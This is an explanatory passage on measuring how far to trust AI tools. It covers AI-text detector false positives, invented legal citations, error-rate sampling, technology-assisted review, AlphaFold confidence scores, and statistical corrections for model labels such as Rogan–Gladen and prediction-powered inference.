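To enforce a disclosure rule, an editor has to identify authors who used AI without saying so. Software that detects AI writing can help, but it sometimes flags text that people wrote themselves. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays by people whose first language was not English. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but few essays by American schoolchildren. Newer detectors may be much better, but the result shows that an error rate measured on one group of writers may not apply to another.

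Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations if few authors break the rule. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, and a journal receives 10,000 papers with no AI disclosure.

| Undisclosed AI papers | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 80 | 4% |
| 200 | 180 | 98 | 35% |

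An editor can't tell which row applies without knowing how common undisclosed AI use is. Disputed cases are also hard to settle, because honest authors can't easily prove they didn't use AI. Investigating every flag protects honest authors but takes time, while ignoring doubtful flags lets more people break the rule.

Invented references are better grounds for a penalty. An editor can ask the author for a copy of the cited work, and an honest author can usually provide one. Software can mistakenly flag real references, but a person can resolve most of those cases with a search. Even so, publishers had acted on almost none of the affected papers by the end of Topaz's audit.

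### Do the rules demand evidence that nobody has?

Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, argues that lawyers can't properly follow the profession's rules with the evidence available. He compared New York's court rules, ethics guidance and training materials with research on appropriate reliance. Understanding a tool's limits requires calibration, and checking in proportion to the task requires knowing how the tool performs on that task. The lawyer then has to decide whether to accept each piece of output.

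To do this well, a lawyer would need to know how often a tool fails at a task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Williams finds that existing studies cover only how often tools fail, and only for particular tools at particular times.

The documents he studied often call for this evidence anyway. Training materials advise lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate. Legal aid organisations are supposed to define their own measures of success, including error rates. A state bar committee acknowledged that independent benchmarks were unavailable, then recommended that lawyers vet tools for reliability. One New York judge improvised reliability experiments while deciding a case.

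Williams argues that institutions substitute procedure for the missing evidence. They require training, written policies, small trials and human review, all of which are easy to document. A firm can show that every lawyer attended a course without knowing whether the course helped them catch errors. Small trials do produce evidence, but firms usually use different methods and keep the results private, so nobody can combine them.

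His example of a written policy that failed, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, is weaker than the rest of his argument because it is stronger evidence of poor compliance than of missing data. A better estimate of the tool's error rate might have told the lawyer how much to check, but it would not have made her follow a policy she had disregarded.

The main reply to Williams is that whoever signs a document must answer for it, whatever anyone knows about the tool. Restrepo and colleagues take this position, and it underlies the rules in New York and Florida. It is practical because the signer decides what to file, and the court has power over the signer but usually not over the tool's developer. Judges also don't have to work out who or what made the error before they can act.

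Williams accepts that the signer is responsible, but argues that a certificate establishes who will take the blame, not whether that person had good reason to rely on the tool. A lawyer can accept responsibility and still not know which of 40 citations to read closely, or whether to spend another hour searching for cases the draft left out.

How much this matters depends on how long checking takes. The table uses the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, assuming that each missed error does as much harm as losing ten hours of work.

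| Check | Time | Worthwhile if the chance of an error is above | What studies have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a case exists | 3 minutes per case | 0.5% | 1.23% to 25% across the ChatGPT models that Liu and colleagues tested |
| Read a case for the cited point | 10 minutes per case | 1.7% | Errors in answers to research questions, but not a general rate for briefs |
| Search for missing authority | 90 minutes per brief | 15% | No general rate for briefs |

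The reply to Williams mostly succeeds for invented cases. Every model in Liu's test exceeded the 0.5% threshold, so a lawyer using one of them should check every case even without knowing the exact rate. A tool that searches a good database may fall below the threshold, but an invented case can do far more harm than ten lost hours, and courts do not accept even a small number of them as normal.

Williams's argument is much stronger for misdescribed and missing cases, because the lawyer doesn't know whether the error rate is above or below the threshold, and the checks take a lot of work. Opinion 512 lets her check less after suitable testing, but that helps her little if she can't tell whether the testing was good enough.

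Many self-represented litigants can search a free archive to see whether a case exists, but they are much less able to judge whether it supports their argument, and they can't hire someone to find out. It is therefore easier to justify holding them responsible for citing cases that don't exist than expecting them to judge how well an AI tool reasons about the law.

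## How can a user measure how far to trust a tool on a given task?

Opinion 512 lets a lawyer check a tool's output less thoroughly after suitable testing, but Williams points out that the rules and guidance he studied don't explain how to follow their own instructions. The basic method is to mark a sample of the tool's work and calculate how often it was wrong:

1. Define the task narrowly and write down what counts as an error.
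2. Grade the errors by how much harm each would do.
3. Draw a random sample from real work.
4. Establish the right answers without the tool.
5. Calculate the error rate and its margin of uncertainty.
6. Repeat the test when the model or the task changes.

### Setting up the test

A task should be narrow enough for one error rate to describe it. "Legal research" is too broad, because a tool that finds famous cases reliably may do badly on unsettled points. Williams adds that results on clean text don't carry over to a 500-page scanned record, and that results from one state or language generally can't be used for another.

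A law firm that wants to know how often its research tool misdescribes what a case decided first needs a written definition of an error. It needs to cover borderline answers, such as a summary that gives the right outcome but leaves out an exception. Otherwise, two people marking the same answers could get different error rates.

A single error rate measures how often a tool fails, but not how much harm its errors do. If 100 descriptions include four wrong page numbers that cost $50 each and one reversed holding that costs $5,000, the reversed holding is one of five errors but accounts for 96% of the loss.

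The sample should come from the firm's own records, because made-up questions are often tidier than real ones. The firm may also need to add extra hard requests. In an earlier example, 10% of a lawyer's requests were hard, and the tool got 30% of those wrong, compared with 2% of the easy ones. A random sample of 100 would include only about ten hard requests. The firm could instead check the tool's answers to 50 requests of each kind and report two error rates. To get an overall rate, it would have to weight the two rates by how common each kind of request is, which gives 4.8%. A plain average would give 16%, which is far too high.

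Whoever marks the answers should read each case and write down what the court decided before seeing the tool's description, because a fluent summary could influence their reading of it. Counting how many drafts reviewers accept unchanged is not a substitute, because a high acceptance rate may reflect a lenient reviewer, as Williams notes.

The test is worth repeating even when the product name hasn't changed. Williams cites research showing that a model's performance can change within a named version, and an unchanged tool can start giving wrong answers when a court overrules a case. A small test can detect some of these changes. Liu and colleagues found that the rate of invented citations rose from 1.23% to 6.57% between two ChatGPT models. A firm that checked about 200 citations from each model would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

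### What a clean result proves

If a marker checks 100 descriptions and finds no errors, the tool's true error rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Higher rates would make a clean sample even less likely, so 3% is called the 95% upper bound. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation, giving an upper bound of about 3/*n* after *n* checks with no errors.

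| Checks with no errors | True error rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 2,300 | 0.13% |

The last row is the standard a tool would have to meet for a 40-citation brief to have only a 5% risk of containing an invented case. Few lawyers could check the 2,300 citations needed to establish that a tool meets it, and checking the 40 in the brief is much less work.

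The uncertainty is also large when the marker finds errors. Three errors in 100 checks give a rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 8.5%. If a rival tool made six errors in 100, the firm would have little reason to think it was really worse.

The rule of three is valid only if errors occur independently. If the 100 descriptions come from only five memos, and the tool tends to get a whole memo right or wrong, the sample provides much less information. In the extreme case, the sample amounts to five checks, and finding no errors rules out only error rates above 45%. Taking one or two descriptions from each of many memos largely avoids this.

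### When a check is worth its cost

The earlier rule for when to check assumed that a check always finds the error. In practice it finds only a share *c* of errors, so checking pays when:

*p* × *c* × *E* > *v*

A check is worthwhile if the average loss it prevents is greater than its cost. Suppose 2% of items are wrong, a check catches 95% of errors and costs $30, and an error that gets through costs $5,000. Checking an item prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.95 × $5,000 = $95, so it is worth the $30. If an error cost only $500, checking would prevent an average loss of $9.50 and wouldn't be worthwhile.

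The formula also shows how much testing a firm needs before it can safely stop checking. If an error costs $5,000, checking saves money whenever the error rate is above $30 / (0.95 × $5,000), or about 0.63%. The error rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 checks that find no errors, so the firm would need about 475 such checks to be confident that it could stop. If an error costs $500, the threshold is 6.3%, and about 48 checks without an error would be enough.

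A lawyer has a duty to read the cases she cites, however low the tool's error rate. She can use the formula to decide whether to do further work, such as paying for a second reader. She can also use it for tasks that carry no such duty, such as sorting her own research notes.

### Sampling in technology-assisted review

Lawyers already measure how far to trust a tool in technology-assisted review, partly because people are poor judges of how complete their own searches are. In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, skilled paralegals searched for documents about a legal matter until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but on average they had found 20%.

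Software can do much better. In a 2009 exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, two teams used technology-assisted methods to search about 836,000 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. Across five requests, their recall averaged 77% and their precision 85%, although people read at most 4.1% of the collection for any request. These were expert teams, so an ordinary firm might not match their results.

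In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck (2012) wrote what appears to be the first court opinion to approve such software. Five women were suing an advertising group for sex discrimination, and the case involved about three million electronic documents. Both sides had agreed to use the software but disagreed about how.

Senior lawyers would label a random sample of 2,399 documents, and others they had found by keyword, as relevant or not, and the software would learn from those labels. They would then check at least 500 more documents in each of seven rounds. Finally, they would read another 2,399 documents, drawn at random from those the software had rejected, to see whether it had missed anything highly relevant. The company agreed to show the other side every document it checked, except privileged ones.

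A random sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate, to within two percentage points and with 95% confidence, what share of three million documents is relevant. For a collection ten times as large, the sample would need only about two more documents. But even a small error rate can mean that many relevant documents are missed. Suppose the software selects 100,000 documents, 20,000 of them relevant, and rejects the other 2.9 million. If 1% of the rejected documents are relevant, the software has missed 29,000 relevant documents, more than the 20,000 it found.

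| Relevant documents in a sample of 2,399 rejected ones | Estimate of relevant documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to about 3,600 | at least about 85% |
| 12 | about 14,500 | about 58% |

In the second row, the search has missed over 40% of the relevant documents, even though only 0.5% of the rejected documents are relevant. Peck recognised that the stopping point should depend on the results. He rejected the company's proposal to hand over only the 40,000 top-ranked documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000, as a "pig in a poke" because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents would be left out.

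Peck also told the parties that the method was "not going to be perfect" and only had to be much better than the alternatives at a lower cost. Courts have accepted technology-assisted review for over a decade, and Williams argues that this is partly because the legal standard is a rate. A search can miss some documents and still be acceptable, whereas a single invented case makes a brief unacceptable.

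### Confidence scores for predicted proteins

AlphaFold, the model that predicts protein shapes, provides biologists with more detailed information than a single error rate. It gives each residue (an amino acid in the protein's chain) a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how well the predicted structure around that residue would match an experimental one, where the match is measured by comparing the distances between nearby atoms in the two structures.

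Scores above 90 indicate very high confidence, and scores below 50 indicate very low confidence. A biologist can use a region with high scores to plan an experiment and treat a region with low scores as unknown. Very low scores can also be informative, because they often occur where a protein has no fixed shape.

Biologists can trust AlphaFold's confidence scores to some extent because researchers have compared them with experiments. In a 2021 paper, John Jumper and colleagues made this comparison for more than 10,000 protein chains from structures released after the model's training data ended. The average score for a chain had a correlation of 0.76 with how well the prediction matched the experiment. That is strong enough to make the scores useful, but many individual scores can still be misleading.

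In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with data from X-ray crystallography. Many matched closely, but about 10% of the predictions with the highest confidence had substantial errors. The confidence scores are also local, so two parts of a protein can each score above 90 even if the model has placed them at the wrong angle to each other. AlphaFold therefore provides a separate estimate of error in their relative positions.

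Chat assistants do not usually provide a confidence score for each sentence. Even if they did, a lawyer would need tests on her own kind of work to know what "90% confident" meant for a case summary.

### Correcting a model's labels

A researcher sometimes needs to know how common something is, rather than which items have it. Suppose a language model reads 10,000 papers and labels 15% of them "positive", meaning they report a certain kind of experiment. Human checks show that its sensitivity is 0.80 (it labels 80% of the truly positive papers as positive) and its specificity is 0.90 (it labels 90% of the others as negative).

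Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula in 1978 that corrects for both kinds of error:

true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the true share is (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.70, or about 7%. Among 1,000 papers, about 71 are therefore positive, and the model finds 57 of them. It also wrongly labels 93 of the 929 negative papers as positive, so it labels 150 papers positive in total, which matches the 0.15 in the formula. More than half of the papers it labels positive are actually negative, even though it labels 89% of all papers correctly.

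The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. If the estimates came from human checks of 100 positive and 100 negative papers, the interval for the true share would run from zero to about 14%.

A weak model makes the corrected figure unstable, because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting this number, known as Youden's *J*, before relying on a correction. With a *J* of 0.70, overestimating specificity by one percentage point raises the estimated share by about 1.3 points. With a *J* of 0.20, it would raise the estimate by almost five points.

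The formula can't give a useful estimate if the model finds no positives, because the result is then zero or less. In one batch described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model checking an AI agent's conversations reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23.

Researchers also have to assume that the model's error rates stay the same across everything it labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments from different reviewers of a paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers applied those figures to 65,704 pairs, and they acknowledge the assumption as a limitation.

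This assumption is especially risky when comparing groups. In the earlier manifesto example, the true share of right-wing sentences was 40% for both parties, but the model's specificity was 0.95 for Labour and 0.85 for the Conservatives.

| Correction | Labour | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 45% |
| Average specificity of 0.90 for both | 36% | 44% |
| Each party's own specificity | 40% | 40% |

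Using one specificity for both parties makes the false difference larger. Fiedler found a real case when language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions. One grader had a *J* of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models gave high confidence to the wrong one being more accurate.

### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

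*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that also combines model labels with human ones, but measures the model's average error directly. A model labels every item, people label a small random sample, and the difference between the two sets of labels on that sample shows how far to adjust the model's overall result.

Suppose the model labels 15% of the 10,000 papers positive. In a random sample of 200, it labels 15.5% positive, while people label 7.5% positive. The model's rate is therefore eight percentage points too high in the sample, and subtracting eight points from 15% gives an adjusted estimate of 7%. The researcher doesn't need to know why the model makes mistakes, but the papers that people label have to represent the whole collection.

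Angelopoulos and colleagues tested prediction-powered inference on a question that biologists had studied using AlphaFold's predictions. Cells chemically modify many proteins after making them, and the biologists wanted to know whether these modifications are more common in regions with no fixed shape. Treating the predictions as facts greatly overestimated the link. The method needed 316 reliable labels to establish that the link existed, compared with 799 when the researchers ignored the predictions. The reduction was smaller in other fields, such as in a study of gene activity that needed 764 labels instead of 900.

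The basic version can do worse than ignoring the model if the model isn't accurate enough. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a version that gives the model's labels a weight, *λ*, based on how informative they are:

estimate = human average + *λ* × (model average on the other items − model average on the human sample)

With *λ* = 0, the model has no influence, and *λ* = 1 gives the basic version. In this example the best *λ* is about 0.36, so the estimate is 7.5% + 0.36 × (15% − 15.5%), or 7.3%.

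The table compares the methods for a collection of 10,000 papers, with 200 random papers labelled by hand. The margins are approximate and use the sensitivity and specificity above.

| Method | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|
| Model labels taken as fact | ±0.7 points, around a figure that is 8 points too high |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±6.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic version | ±4.5 points |
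| Human labels alone | ±3.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted version | ±3.1 points |

The method with the smallest margin of error gives the wrong answer, because labelling more papers reduces random error but not the model's bias. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than human labels alone because it uses the 200 papers only to estimate the model's error rates and doesn't use the number of positives among them. It is more useful when the human labels don't come from a random sample, for example when a researcher chose to check equal numbers of positive and negative papers. Lee and colleagues show that it can remain unbiased then, provided the model's error rates on the checked papers also hold for the full set.

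The weighted version reduces the number of human labels needed here by about a quarter, from 200 to 150. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a general rule that the saving is roughly *R*², the share of the variation in human labels that the model's labels explain. A model that labels about 89% of papers correctly saves only 25% because positive papers are rare, and it wrongly flags about 1.6 papers for each positive paper it finds.

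With very few human labels, even the weighted version may not help. *No Free Lunch* (2025) suggests that the correlation between model and human labels should exceed about 1/√(*n*/2 − 2), where *n* is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.58 for ten labels, which is higher than the correlation of 0.50 in this example, but it falls to 0.10 for 200 labels.

Law firms could use the same method to measure a research tool's error rate. A second model would grade thousands of the tool's answers, and lawyers would grade a random sample of a few hundred. The lawyers' grades would correct the second model's bias, so its grades wouldn't have to be reliable. But the second model would save little work if its grades barely correlated with the lawyers' grades.

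### What sampling can't settle

Sampling can reveal omissions only if someone has independently found the missing material. A firm could reduce that work by testing the tool on questions from old cases that its lawyers researched thoroughly without AI, then counting the important authorities it misses. Even if the tool missed nothing in 30 old cases, it could still leave out something important in about 10% of new ones. The lawyers may also have missed authorities, which a comparison with their work would not reveal.

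Rare but severe errors are also hard to measure. If one answer in 1,000 contains a disastrous mistake, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none. If that mistake costs $500,000, it adds $500 to the average loss per answer, far more than the $30 cost of checking the answer. A clean sample of 100 is therefore poor evidence that the firm can stop checking for such errors.

Some legal questions have no agreed answer, so part of a tool's measured error rate may come from how the answers were marked. If a tool gets 2% of answers wrong, and a marker catches every error but also rejects 5% of the sound answers, the measured error rate is 6.9%. Two people can mark the same answers separately to show how often they disagree, but they may agree on a wrong mark because they share a mistaken view of the law. Williams suggests that a testing system should allow several standards of correctness,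 since an answer that is right in one jurisdiction may be wrong in another.

A firm can estimate how often a tool produces a faulty memo by sampling its requests and checking the resulting memos, just as it can estimate how often review software misclassifies a document. Williams's argument that a judgement about one generated document doesn't carry over to the next therefore goes slightly too far. The bigger obstacles are that checking each memo takes work and that next month's requests may differ from the sample.

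A tool's error rate can't show whether a particular memo is sound. If a lawyer knows that the tool misdescribes 2% of the cases it cites, she can expect about one error in a memo that cites 50, but she still has to read the cases to find it.
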